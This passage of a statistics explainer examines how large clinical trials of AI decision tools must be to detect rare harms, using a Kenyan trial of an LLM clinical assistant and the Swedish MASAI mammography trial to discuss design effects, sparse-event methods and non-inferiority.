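A 13% relative reduction would lower a 2% failure rate to 1.74%. Detecting that difference would take about 128,000 patients, assuming a design effect of 1.5 and no loss to follow-up. The trial analysed 9,347 patients, which gave it roughly a 12% chance of detecting a reduction that small and a 90% chance of detecting the halving it was designed to find.

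Agweyu and colleagues attribute the trial's limited precision to fewer events than they had anticipated and a smaller effect than they had planned for. The first reason is hard to reconcile with their own figures. Treatment failed for 2.0% of control patients, exactly the rate in the plan, so the optimistic assumption was the size of the effect.

Investigators could instead have started from the smallest benefit that would justify using the tool. The language model cost about 4 US cents per patient. If it prevented 2.6 failures per 1,000 patients (a 13% fall), each prevented failure would cost about $15 in model fees. Staff time and software maintenance would add to that, but a clinic might well pay for an effect of this size. The trial had little chance of detecting it. Cheap tools need large trials because even a slight benefit or harm can decide whether they are worth having.

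### Hospitalisations and deaths

Serious adverse events affected 0.37% of the trial's control patients (17 of 4,654). The table shows the formula's results for that rate and three others. Each result is the total number of patients needed across both groups, assuming 80% power and a design effect of 1.5, with no allowance for patients lost to follow-up.

| Control rate | Doubling | 50% rise | 25% rise | 25% fall | Halving |
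|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (treatment failure) | 3,400 | 11,500 | 41,400 | 32,400 | 6,900 |
| 1% | 6,900 | 23,200 | 83,800 | 65,300 | 14,000 |
| 0.37% (serious adverse events) | 19,000 | 63,300 | 228,000 | 178,000 | 38,100 |
| 0.06% (deaths) | 118,000 | 392,000 | 1.4 million | 1.1 million | 235,000 |

In each column, the number of patients needed is almost inversely proportional to the control rate. This is because a trial needs a certain number of events, which depends almost entirely on the relative effect. With a design effect of 1.5, detecting a doubling or a halving takes about 106 events in the two groups together. A 25% fall takes about 580 and a 25% rise about 950. The 2026 trial recorded 33 serious adverse events. Readers can quickly check any proposed trial by multiplying its number of patients by the expected event rate and comparing the result with these figures.

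With the number of patients it analysed, the Kenyan trial had about a 50% chance of detecting a doubling of serious adverse events, and a much lower chance of detecting a smaller increase. Smaller increases would still matter, because Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day. If every visit carried the risk seen in the trial, a 25% rise would mean roughly one extra hospitalisation or death a day.

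The formula relies on an approximation that works poorly when events are very few, so the bottom row of the table is a rough guide. Investigators planning a trial with deaths as the outcome usually check the answer by simulation. They generate thousands of trials on a computer, using the assumed event rates and differences between clinicians, and analyse each one as they would the real data. The share of these trials that give a statistically significant result is the power.

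### The proposal to extend the trial

After the first meeting of the trial's safety board, PATH contracted two independent academics, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, to calculate how many more patients the trial would need if a reduction in serious adverse events became an additional primary outcome. Their simulations indicated that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues write that, given the logistics and cost, and after discussion among "the relevant stakeholders", they decided not to extend the trial.

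They cite the simulations as a personal communication dated 25 July 2025, nine days after enrolment ended, and do not report the difference, power or degree of clustering that Das and Watson assumed. The figure is still plausible, because with a design effect of 1.5 the formula gives 100,000 patients as the number needed to detect a fall of about a third in serious adverse events.

When the trial was published, its senior author, Bilal Mateen, gave a more exact number in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). He said that treatment failures are too rare in primary care and that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The article does not specify how large that difference would be. The formula gives 139,000 both for a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.75% and for a 28% fall in serious adverse events, so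 the outcome can't be inferred from the number alone. Anyone quoting the 139,000 or the 100,000 as the size a safety trial needs should also state the outcome and the effect, since the trials in the table range from 3,400 patients to more than a million.

The decision not to extend the trial is understandable. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, and at that pace enrolling 100,000 would have taken nearly two and a half years. By then the tested version of GPT-4o would have been long out of date, and Agweyu and colleagues already describe their results as a benchmark for one moment in the technology's development.

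Investigators can safely extend a trial part-way through if they recalculate its size from the event rate in both groups combined. If they instead look at the difference between the groups and continue only when it seems promising, chance differences are more likely to reach significance, and the usual 5% threshold no longer limits false positives to 5%. Agweyu and colleagues say the simulations used "the initial results" without specifying which results, but this doesn't affect the trial's findings because nobody extended it.

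### Deriving the design effect

The calculations so far use the trial's design effect of 1.5, which comes from some short algebra. Suppose each clinician sees m patients, each patient's outcome has variance σ², and the outcomes of any two patients of the same clinician have a correlation of ρ, the intracluster correlation coefficient. This coefficient is 0 if clinicians do not differ and 1 if all patients of the same clinician have the same outcome.

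The variance of the clinician's total number of events has two parts. The m patients contribute σ² each. The m(m − 1) ordered pairs of patients contribute ρσ² each. Added together, they make mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. If the patients were independent, the variance would be mσ². Clustering therefore multiplies the variance, and with it the required sample size, by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The Kenyan trial planned for 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of 0.5 ÷ 89, or about 0.0056. Even a ρ this small means that clinicians differ considerably. For an event that either happens or doesn't, ρ equals the variance of the clinicians' underlying rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. At an average failure rate of 2%, a ρ of 0.0056 means that the clinicians' rates have a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so individual rates of 1%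 and 3% would both be unremarkable.

The formula assumes that every clinician sees the same number of patients. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a version for unequal numbers, which replaces m with the average number multiplied by 1 + cv², where cv is the standard deviation of the numbers divided by their average. If the Kenyan clinicians' patient numbers had a cv of 0.5, the design effect would be 1.63 and the reconstructed total would rise from 7,700 to 8,400. Variation of about that size is likely in clinics where some staff work part-time or mostly at night.

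### The limit set by the number of clinicians

The design effect grows with m, so each extra patient of the same clinician adds less information than the one before. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent patients who would provide the same information. With k clinicians in total, it is km ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. As m increases, this approaches a ceiling of k ÷ ρ. For 100 clinicians and a ρ of 0.0056, the ceiling is about 17,800, however many patients each clinician sees.

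The two Kenyan studies illustrate the diminishing return from adding patients per clinician. The 2025 study had about 373 visits per clinician, and the 2026 trial had about 91 patients per clinician. For an outcome with a ρ of 0.0056, the 2025 study's 39,579 visits would be worth about 12,800 independent ones, and the trial's 9,347 patients about 6,200. The 2025 study was about four times as large but would provide only about twice as much information.

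The sample sizes in the table above are based on a fixed design effect of 1.5, which means that a larger trial would have to recruit more clinicians, with 90 patients each. Detecting a doubling of serious adverse events would then take 19,000 patients and about 210 clinicians, and detecting a 25% fall would take 178,000 patients and nearly 2,000 clinicians, compared with just over 100 clinicians at Penda.

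Hemming and colleagues provide a test for trials that cannot recruit more clusters. It compares nρ with k, where n is the number of patients per group that an individually randomised trial would need and k is now the number of clusters per group. If nρ is at least k, the trial cannot reach its planned power, however many patients each cluster recruits. If nρ is less than k, the trial is feasible and needs n(1 − ρ) ÷ (k − nρ) patients per cluster.

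One example is a trial of lay support workers for breastfeeding mothers in the English West Midlands, which could randomise only 40 teams of midwives. It aimed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, which needs 385 women per group under individual randomisation. If ρ is 0.005, multiplying it by 385 gives 1.9, well below the 20 teams per group, and 22 women per team are enough. If ρ is 0.07, which similar trials had also reported, the result is 27. This exceeds 20, so no number of women per team would give 80% power, and the smallest rise the trial could detect would be about 12 percentage points.

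The same test can be applied to Penda, with 50 clinicians per group and a ρ of 0.0056:

- **Treatment failure, 2% to 1%.** The product is 2,320 × 0.0056 = 13, so the trial is feasible.
- **Serious adverse events, doubling from 0.37%.** The product is 6,325 × 0.0056 = 36, which is still below 50. But each clinician would have to contribute about 435 patients, for a total of 43,500 instead of 19,000.
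- **Serious adverse events, 25% fall.** The product is 59,200 × 0.0056 = 333. Penda's clinicians could not supply an answer if they saw patients for the rest of their careers.

With 100 clinicians and unlimited patients, the smallest detectable rise in serious adverse events is from 0.37% to about 0.67%, which lies between the last two cases. Extending the Kenyan trial within Penda would therefore have faced this limit as well as the cost, unless ρ for serious adverse events is much lower than 0.0056.

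### Choosing a value for ρ

ρ is probably lower for serious adverse events. Suppose clinicians differ in their rates of these events by the same proportion as in their failure rates, with a standard deviation of about half the average. Because ρ is the variance of the rates divided by p(1 − p), and the variance shrinks with the square of the average rate, ρ then falls roughly in proportion to the event rate. At a rate of 0.37%, it would be about 0.001. A trial with 100 clinicians could then detect a doubling of serious adverse events with about 14,500 patients, a third of the earlier figure. A 25% fall would still be too small to detect, though by a much smaller margin.

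Published values of ρ also tend to be lower for rarer outcomes. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* lists ρ for dozens of complications of pregnancy and childbirth, in clusters averaging 354 women. It was 0.005 for both uterine rupture (0.3% of women) and acute fatty liver (0.2%), and 0.248 for postpartum haemorrhage (12.5%). The relation is loose, since thyrotoxic crises were rarer still (0.1%) but had a slightly higher ρ of 0.007. Because the clusters were large, uterine rupture had a design effect of 2.1 despite its low ρ.

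These values may not carry over to a clinic in Nairobi. Pagel, Prost and colleagues (2011), in *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes*, note that most estimates for births come from hospital-based studies and may not reflect outcomes in the community. Data from primary care are closer to what a trial like Penda's needs, though most come from studies that treat the whole practice as the cluster. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* reports a median ρ of 0.01 in 17 primary care trials. It also cites two larger collections. One has 1,039 values, with an overall figure of 0.01 and the middle half between 0 and 0.03. The other has 145 values, with a median of 0.045.

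The Kenyan trial's implied ρ is lower than all these averages. With 90 patients per clinician, a ρ of 0.01 would have given a design effect of 1.89 and a target of about 9,700 patients, and a ρ of 0.045 a design effect of 5 and a target of nearly 26,000. A lower value is defensible for a 2% event because the published averages mix common and rare outcomes, but Agweyu and colleagues do not give a source for theirs.

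For a trial that randomises clinicians, the best published values of ρ would be those calculated with each clinician as a cluster. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* reports such values for Australian general practitioners, and they were fairly stable across two independent samples. A clinic network with electronic records can do better by estimating ρ from its own past visits, at least for outcomes it records, such as referrals and return visits.

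Researchers report ρ for yes-or-no outcomes on either the proportion scale, which the design effect formula requires, or the scale of a logistic model, the kind that produces odds ratios. Anyone looking up a value therefore has to check which scale it is on. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, an analysis of type 2 diabetes care in UK general practices, gives both and reports that the logistic values for clinical events were much larger. The gap is very large for rare events. Differences between clinicians that produce a ρ of 0.0056 on the proportion scale correspond to about 0.07 on the logistic scale. Using 0.07 in the formula would give a design effect of about 7 instead of 1.5.

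Because ρ is uncertain, investigators may be tempted to assume a smaller value when a plausible one would make the trial impossible. Hemming and colleagues strongly discourage this, because the trial would probably lose power and produce a non-significant result. A protocol should show the sample size for several values of ρ, including one higher than the investigators expect.

### Allowing for patients lost to follow-up

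The last step is to allow for patients whose outcomes will be unknown. If a share L of patients will be lost, investigators divide the required number by 1 − L. Some multiply by 1 + L instead, which makes little difference when losses are 10% but leaves the trial far too small when they are 60%, as in the 2025 Penda study. At that rate, a trial that needs 6,950 known outcomes would have to enroll about 17,400 patients. Multiplying by 1.6 gives 11,100, of whom only 4,400 would have a known outcome.

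The allowance also has to cover patients whom the investigators exclude. In the Kenyan trial, 10,591 eligible patients consented and 9,347 entered the main analysis, a drop of 12%. Only about 1% were lost to follow-up. The largest group of excluded patients, 570 people, had seen a clinician who had not consented to take part.

Enrolling extra patients to replace those lost to follow-up restores the planned precision only if the missing patients are as likely as the others to have had a serious adverse event. Precision depends on the number of events recorded, and telephone follow-up is more likely to miss patients who have died or are in hospital than those who have recovered. If a trial loses 10% of all patients but 40% of those with a serious adverse event, it needs about 67% more patients to record the planned number of events. The usual allowance, based on the 10% overall loss, adds only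 about 11%.

Enlarging a trial to allow for missing follow-up does not remove the bias that missing follow-up can cause. For example, a tool might have no effect on hospitalisation in a trial with 10,000 patients in each group. Suppose callers reach 90% of the patients who were not hospitalised. Among hospitalised patients, they reach 80% in the control group but only 60% in the AI group, perhaps because alerts send more of the AI group to a large hospital far from home.

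| | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients hospitalised | 100 | 100 |
| Hospitalised patients reached | 80 | 60 |
| Other patients reached | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| Share lost to follow-up | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Hospitalisation rate among patients reached | 0.89% | 0.67% |

The tool appears to prevent a quarter of hospitalisations, although it prevents none. Losses are close to the 10% that the Kenyan trial planned for and almost equal in the two groups, so they would probably not cause concern. With 10,000 patients per group, the false reduction is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09, ignoring clustering). With 100,000 per group and the same pattern of losses, the false reduction is still a quarter, but the confidence interval is about a third as wide and the result is highly significant.

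## Interpreting a trial that saw few harms or none

In the 2026 Kenyan trial, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI assistance and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, which gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. But Agweyu and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which points towards fewer failures with AI assistance. The two ratios differ because the adjusted one accounts for clinic and clinician.

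### How adjustment reversed the direction

The two groups came from different mixes of clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. The eight clinics, out of 16, that had more AI patients than control patients account for 70% of the AI group but only 32% of the control group. If treatment fails more often at those eight clinics for reasons unrelated to the tool, the AI group would be expected to have more treatment failures even if the tool had no effect.

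The article does not report failures by clinic and group, so the split of failures between the two sets of clinics in this table is invented to show how the reversal can happen. The patient numbers and the bottom row are real.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Eight clinics with more AI patients | 87 of 3,291 (2.6%) | 52 of 1,511 (3.4%) |
| Eight clinics with more control patients | 15 of 1,402 (1.1%) | 42 of 3,143 (1.3%) |
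| All clinics | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |

Failure is rarer with the tool in each set of clinics but more common with it when the sets are combined, an example of Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each set and then pooling the two comparisons gives an odds ratio of 0.77, the same as the trial's.

This requires failures to be about two and a half times as common in the first eight clinics as in the others. That gap is large but not absurd, since some clinics may see sicker patients or be closer to a hospital, and in the 2025 study Korom and colleagues found notable variation between clinics in clinicians' error rates. The real pattern across 16 clinics and 103 clinicians is certainly less tidy than the table.

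Age, sex and diagnosis do not explain the reversal, because they were nearly the same in the two groups. When Agweyu's team added them to the model, along with the time of the visit and the clinician's experience, the odds ratio moved only from 0.77 to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). Odds ratios also tend to move away from 1 when a model accounts for differences between clinics, even if the groups are perfectly balanced. That could explain a change from 0.80 to 0.77, but not a change from 1.08 to below 1.

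The 2025 study had less of this problem because Penda split the clinicians within each clinic. But Penda's clinicians work at more than one clinic, so no allocation could have balanced the patients exactly.

Failure rates of about 2.4% without the tool and 1.8% with it, in the same mix of clinics, would fit both the overall rate and the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool (interval from 13 fewer to one more), whereas the raw counts show 1.5 more per 1,000.

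### How much each patient counts

Adjusting for the clinician also changes how much each patient counts. Every patient counts equally in a raw percentage, but in the mixed-effects model the trial used, each additional patient of the same clinician counts for less. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2023) gives the weight of a cluster of n patients in the simplest such model as n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With the ρ of 0.0056 implied by the Kenyan trial's plan, a clinician with 270 patients has about four times the weight of one with 30, compared with nine times in the raw percentages. If a few very busy clinicians in the AI group had high failure rates, the model would reduce their influence and the odds ratio would fall.

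The weighting makes little difference if busy and less busy clinicians have similar patients and benefit equally from the tool. If they don't, the model's estimate is neither the average effect per patient nor the average effect per clinician. Kahan and colleagues showed how much this can matter when they reanalysed a trial of sedation in 2,449 critically ill children, in 31 clusters of 12 to 272. The outcome was noisy breathing after removal of the breathing tube, a sign of a narrowed airway. The odds ratio was 1.38 (p = 0.17) for one kind of average effect and 1.83 (p = 0.03) for another. The harm was statistically significant with methods that gave every child equal weight, but not with the mixed-effects model.

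*Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (Blette, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal test for the problem and software to run it. The test checks whether the effect changes when the analyst gives equal weight to each cluster instead of each patient.

### What to check when adjustment changes the answer

- **Whether the investigators chose the adjustment in advance.** Otherwise they could have tried several models and kept the most favourable. The Kenyan trial's protocol and analysis plan are public, so readers can check.
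- **Failures in each clinic and each group.** These show whether the reversal comes from a general pattern or from one place. Leaving out Zimmerman, which saw 23% of the AI patients, would be an obvious test.
- **How the model handles clinics.** The trial used random effects, which pull each clinic's estimated failure rate towards the average and so leave some of the imbalance uncorrected. Korom and colleagues used fixed effects for clinics, which avoid this, and the trial's result should survive the same treatment.
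- **Whether supporting analyses are really separate.** A Bayesian model of the trial gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.76 (0.50 to 1.12) and favoured the tool in 14 of 16 clinics. But it pulls each clinic's estimate towards the pooled one, so the 14 clinics do not amount to 14 confirmations.

The adjusted estimate is more trustworthy than the raw one, because the raw comparison ignores a plain imbalance between clinics. Still, a benefit that appears only after modelling is weaker evidence than one also visible in the counts. Agweyu's team concludes that any benefit is probably modest. That may well be right, but the interval includes a 45% reduction in the odds of failure, close to the halving that the trial was designed to detect.

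Press coverage shows why a report should give the raw and adjusted results together. Michigan Public described a 23% decrease in treatment failures, based on the adjusted odds ratio, without mentioning that there were more failures with the tool. The University of Birmingham gave the raw 2.2% and 2.0% but left out the adjusted estimate. People who read only one of these accounts would come away with the opposite impression from those who read only the other.

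### Hospitalisation or death

In the AI group, 14 patients (0.30%) went to hospital or died within 14 days, against 17 (0.37%) in the control group. The crude and adjusted odds ratios agree here, at 0.82 and 0.77. The trouble is the adjusted interval, which runs from 0.30 to 1.94 (p = 0.60). Applied to the control group's rate of 3.7 per 1,000, it allows the following:

| Adjusted odds ratio | Change in hospitalisations or deaths | Across 400,000 visits a year |
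|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (lower limit) | 2.6 fewer per 1,000 patients | About 1,000 fewer |
| 0.77 (estimate) | 0.8 fewer per 1,000 | About 340 fewer |
| 1.94 (upper limit) | 3.4 more per 1,000 | About 1,400 more |

The last column is based on Penda's annual number of visits, on the assumption that each carries the same risk as a visit in the trial. The tool may prevent seven in ten of these events, make no difference, or nearly double them.

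With so few events, a handful of patients can change the comparison. The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, but the comparison contains only 31 patients. Either some patients had two events or some events occurred in patients outside the main analysis, and the article does not specify which. If two more patients belonged in the AI group, the count would be 16 against 17. Serious events among the 90 patients lost to follow-up could change it further. The article also does not break down the six deaths by group, so readers can't tell whether deaths and admissions differed in the same direction. Agweyu's team has put a list of the events in a public repository.

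### The rule of three

Reviewers judged none of the serious events to be related to AI Consult. Zero events among 4,693 patients does not mean zero risk, and a short calculation gives an upper limit. Suppose each patient has the same probability p of a serious event caused by the tool, and the patients are independent. The probability that none of n patients has such an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

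1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true risk were higher than 3 ÷ n, the chance of seeing no events in n patients would be less than one in 20. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications use this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30.

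For the Kenyan trial, the one-sided upper 95% limit is 3 ÷ 4,693, or 6.4 per 10,000. Across Penda's 400,000 annual visits, that would be about 250 serious events a year, though the true number may be far smaller or zero. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval is 3.7 ÷ 4,693, which would be about 310 events a year across the same visits.

The result assumes that patients are independent and that reviewers recognised every event the tool caused. Both assumptions are doubtful here. Harm may cluster among the patients of the few clinicians who accept every recommendation. With a design effect of 1.5, the 4,693 patients are equivalent to about 3,130 independent ones, and the limit rises to 9.6 per 10,000, or 380 a year. If reviewers recognised only half of the events the tool caused, the original limit doubles to 13 per 10,000, or about 510 a year. They could have recognised even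 fewer, because reviewing cases one by one is a poor way to detect a slight increase in ordinary admissions.

Comparing the groups gives an upper limit of 34 extra events per 10,000 patients, much higher than the 6.4 based on the reviewers' judgements of cause. The comparison is imprecise because it includes hospitalisations and deaths that would have happened anyway, and their number varies by chance. The lower limit is reliable only if the reviewers judged cause correctly, so the higher one is the better choice for a reader who doubts that they could recognise the harm.

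A 6.4 that is higher than another tool's estimated rate also doesn't show that AI Consult is more dangerous, because the 6.4 is a deliberately pessimistic limit and the other figure is a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three on this ground.

### Methods for sparse events

The usual confidence interval for an odds ratio relies on an approximation that is poor when events are few, and it cannot be calculated when one group has no events. If all six deaths in the trial had occurred in the control group, the estimated odds ratio would be 0, its logarithm would be minus infinity, and ordinary logistic regression would not give a usable result.

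*Exact methods* avoid the approximation by calculating the probability of every possible result. With 31 events in two groups of nearly equal size, they calculate how often chance would divide the events 14 to 17 or more unevenly. The exact interval for the ratio of the two event rates is about 0.37 to 1.76, compared with 0.40 to 1.66 from the usual formula. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat patients as independent. To account for clustering by clinician, an analyst can randomly reassign whole clinicians to the two groups thousands of times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed.

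*Penalised methods* pull extreme estimates back towards plausible values. The best known is Firth's method, which in a simple comparison of two groups is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event to each group. In the invented case with all six deaths in the control group, it gives an odds ratio of 0.08 instead of 0. Standard versions of the method do not account for clinicians, so analysts still need to do that separately.

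Mixed-effects models like the trial's account for differences between clinicians, but when events are this rare, the data contain hardly any information about how large those differences are. Unless handovers were involved, the 31 patients with serious events had at most 31 different clinicians, so at least 72 of the 103 clinicians had no such patient in the analysis.

*Bayesian methods* combine the data with a prior, which describes the effects considered plausible before the trial. Someone who thinks advice on a screen is unlikely to halve or double hospitalisations and deaths might reasonably choose a prior centred on no effect, with 95% of its probability between odds ratios of 0.5 and 2. Combining this prior with the trial's odds ratio of 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) gives about 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.59. This interval is narrower and excludes a doubling, but nearly two-thirds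 of the information comes from the prior. The analysis is honest if the investigators disclose this and show the results under other priors.

The choice matters even more when there are no events. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's. With a prior based on the expectation that the new agent will resemble the old one, the upper limit drops to 0.11%.

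An analysis that leaves out prior knowledge still depends on the choice of prior. Winkler and colleagues show that priors meant to express ignorance give different results when the count is zero. For the 4,693 Kenyan patients, a prior that treats every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an upper limit of 6.4 per 10,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 4.1. At Penda, this choice, which many readers would overlook, changes the upper limit from about 260 events a year to about 160.

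### Showing that a tool is not worse

A non-significant difference means that the confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect. It may also include serious harm, as the interval for hospitalisation or death does. A trial shows that a tool is acceptably safe on an outcome only if the interval excludes a harm of a stated size. Non-inferiority trials are designed to test this.

Before the trial starts, the investigators choose a margin, which is the largest increase in harm they would tolerate. The choice is partly a value judgement. A tool that costs 4 cents a patient and improves the notes might justify one extra return visit per 1,000 patients, but hardly one extra death. They then test the hypothesis that the increase in harm is at least as large as the margin, and reject it if the upper limit of the 95% interval is below the margin. The trial has to be large enough to make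 the interval that narrow, which for serious events takes far more patients than Penda enrolled.

If the margin were an odds ratio of 1.25, the Kenyan trial's result for treatment failure would pass, because its upper limit is 1.08. The result for hospitalisation or death would fail, because its upper limit is 1.94. It would pass only with a margin of around 2, which would mean accepting almost twice as many of these events.

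None of this demonstrates safety, because nobody set a margin for acceptable harm beforehand. PATH was announced as a trial of benefit, not one meant to rule out harm. Once the upper limit is known to be 1.94, anyone can choose a margin of 2 and claim that the result falls within it.

A very large trial can show that a tool is significantly worse than usual care and also non-inferior to it. With a margin of 1.25, an odds ratio of 1.10 with an interval from 1.02 to 1.18 would show both, because the whole interval lies above 1 and below the margin. Readers would then need to decide whether they agree with the margin.

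Margins for rare events need particular care when investigators express them as absolute differences, because a small absolute margin can allow a large relative increase. If an event affects 0.37% of control patients, a margin of one percentage point would allow a rise to 1.37%, nearly four times the control rate.

Poor trial conduct, such as contamination, also makes non-inferiority easier to show. A configuration error in the Kenyan trial briefly gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult. This affected 45 visits, too few to matter much, but clinicians who ignore the tool's advice have the same effect on a larger scale. Investigators therefore usually repeat a non-inferiority analysis among patients whose care followed the protocol. In the Kenyan trial, both analyses gave an odds ratio of 0.77 for treatment failure.

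### Was the assistance "safe"?

Agweyu and colleagues write in their abstract that the assistance "was safe". They warn in the discussion against taking the lack of a difference between the groups as "evidence of safety equivalence", and add that the trial had no prespecified non-inferiority or safety framework.

There is a good case for the abstract's wording. It describes only this trial, in the past tense. The panel traced no serious event to the tool, and the AI group had slightly fewer such events. An independent board could have recommended stopping the trial over safety concerns, but the trial ran to its planned end. The adjusted result is also compatible with an increase in treatment failure of at most about one per 1,000 patients. No study can prove that a treatment never causes harm, and doctors routinely call a treatment safe when its known risks are small enough to accept. If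 calling a tool safe required a trial of 100,000 patients, hardly any primary care software would qualify, and clinics would still have to decide whether to use such tools.

The argument for the warning is that a health ministry that reads "safe" in an abstract will probably take it as a prediction about its own clinics, although the trial's data are compatible with a near doubling of hospitalisations and deaths. Doctors accept uncertain risks from a treatment partly because it has a proven benefit, but this trial did not establish that patients recovered better. The panel's verdicts do not settle the question of safety, because the panel could miss a small rise in hospitalisations and deaths. The qualification is also easily lost. The University of Birmingham announced that the tool was safe, with no evidence of harm and similar numbers of deaths and hospital admissions in the two groups.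 It mentioned that detecting modest effects on these events might take more than 100,000 patients, but not that the trial could not rule out a large increase.

The warning fits the data better. An abstract of the same length could have reported that reviewers attributed no serious event to AI Consult and that the trial was too small to rule out a near doubling of hospitalisations and deaths.

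## Designs that can detect rarer harms

Enrolling more of Penda's patients would have improved the precision of the Kenyan result on hospitalisations and deaths only up to a point, because the information available from about 100 clinicians is limited. To detect rarer harms, investigators have to record more events, get more information from each clinician, or measure something other than events.

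### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a trial of AI in breast cancer screening, randomised 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025). Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

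A single radiologist may overlook a cancer that a second would have caught. Counting the cancers found at screening can't reveal this, because the overlooked ones are not in the count. The investigators therefore chose interval cancers as the primary outcome. These are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, explains in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that interval cancers are typically more aggressive than others and that their frequency is a central measure of how well screening works.

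The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), sets a non-inferiority margin of 20% more interval cancers and presents it as a trade-off with workload. At the control group's rate, that is one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women. The margin is less strict than it looks, because radiologists could have spotted only a minority of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates of 20–30%. If the true share is 25%, a 20% rise in interval cancers would mean 80% more overlooked cancers.

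*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), with the upper limit just inside the margin of 1.20. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the confidence interval for the absolute difference as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

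The trial nearly failed. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, and two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20. At these event rates, a tool with no effect on interval cancers would have had less than a 25% chance of passing. An 80% chance would have required about 540,000 women. Hernström and colleagues estimated that the 20% margin required 100,000 women, but at the observed rate that is enough only if the tool reduces interval cancers by more than a fifth.

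In the trial, screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance aside, most of the other 65 extra cancers would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused trouble. Treating cancers that would never have caused trouble is a harm called overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that neither overdiagnosis nor death from breast cancer was an endpoint in any of the trial's three analyses.

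### Following patients through registries

MASAI could follow so many women because it required little contact with them. Women received information about the trial with their ordinary screening invitation and could opt out at the visit. The Swedish ethics authority waived written consent, and only 172 women declined. The hospital's image archive randomised each examination automatically. The investigators planned to wait until every woman had at least two years of follow-up, plus six months for the cancer registry to record late diagnoses. Only 19 of the randomised women were missing from the analysis.

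The drawback was that nearly five years passed between the first enrolment and the main result. Registry follow-up also requires a registry that covers everyone and records the outcome in the same way for both groups. A woman who moves abroad and develops cancer there can appear healthy in a Swedish registry. This mistake would be far more common in a Nairobi trial that relied on Penda's own records.

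Trials in national health systems can be larger still. The University of Oxford's AgeX trial, which tests an extra screening invitation, not AI, randomised 2.8 million younger and 1.7 million older women in England between 2009 and 2020. It obtains their outcomes from National Health Service records. The main analyses will include only 2 million of the younger women and 1 million of the older ones, partly because they are limited to women whom investigators can link to those records. The interim report on deaths will cover the period to December 2026 and the final report the period to December 2031. Follow-up this long is less useful for AI, because few products will still be in use 20 years after a trial of them begins.

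### Enrolling patients at higher risk

A trial would need about 178,000 patients to detect a 25% fall in serious adverse events from the Kenyan control rate of 0.37%. If the control rate were 4%, it would need about 16,000 to detect the same relative fall.

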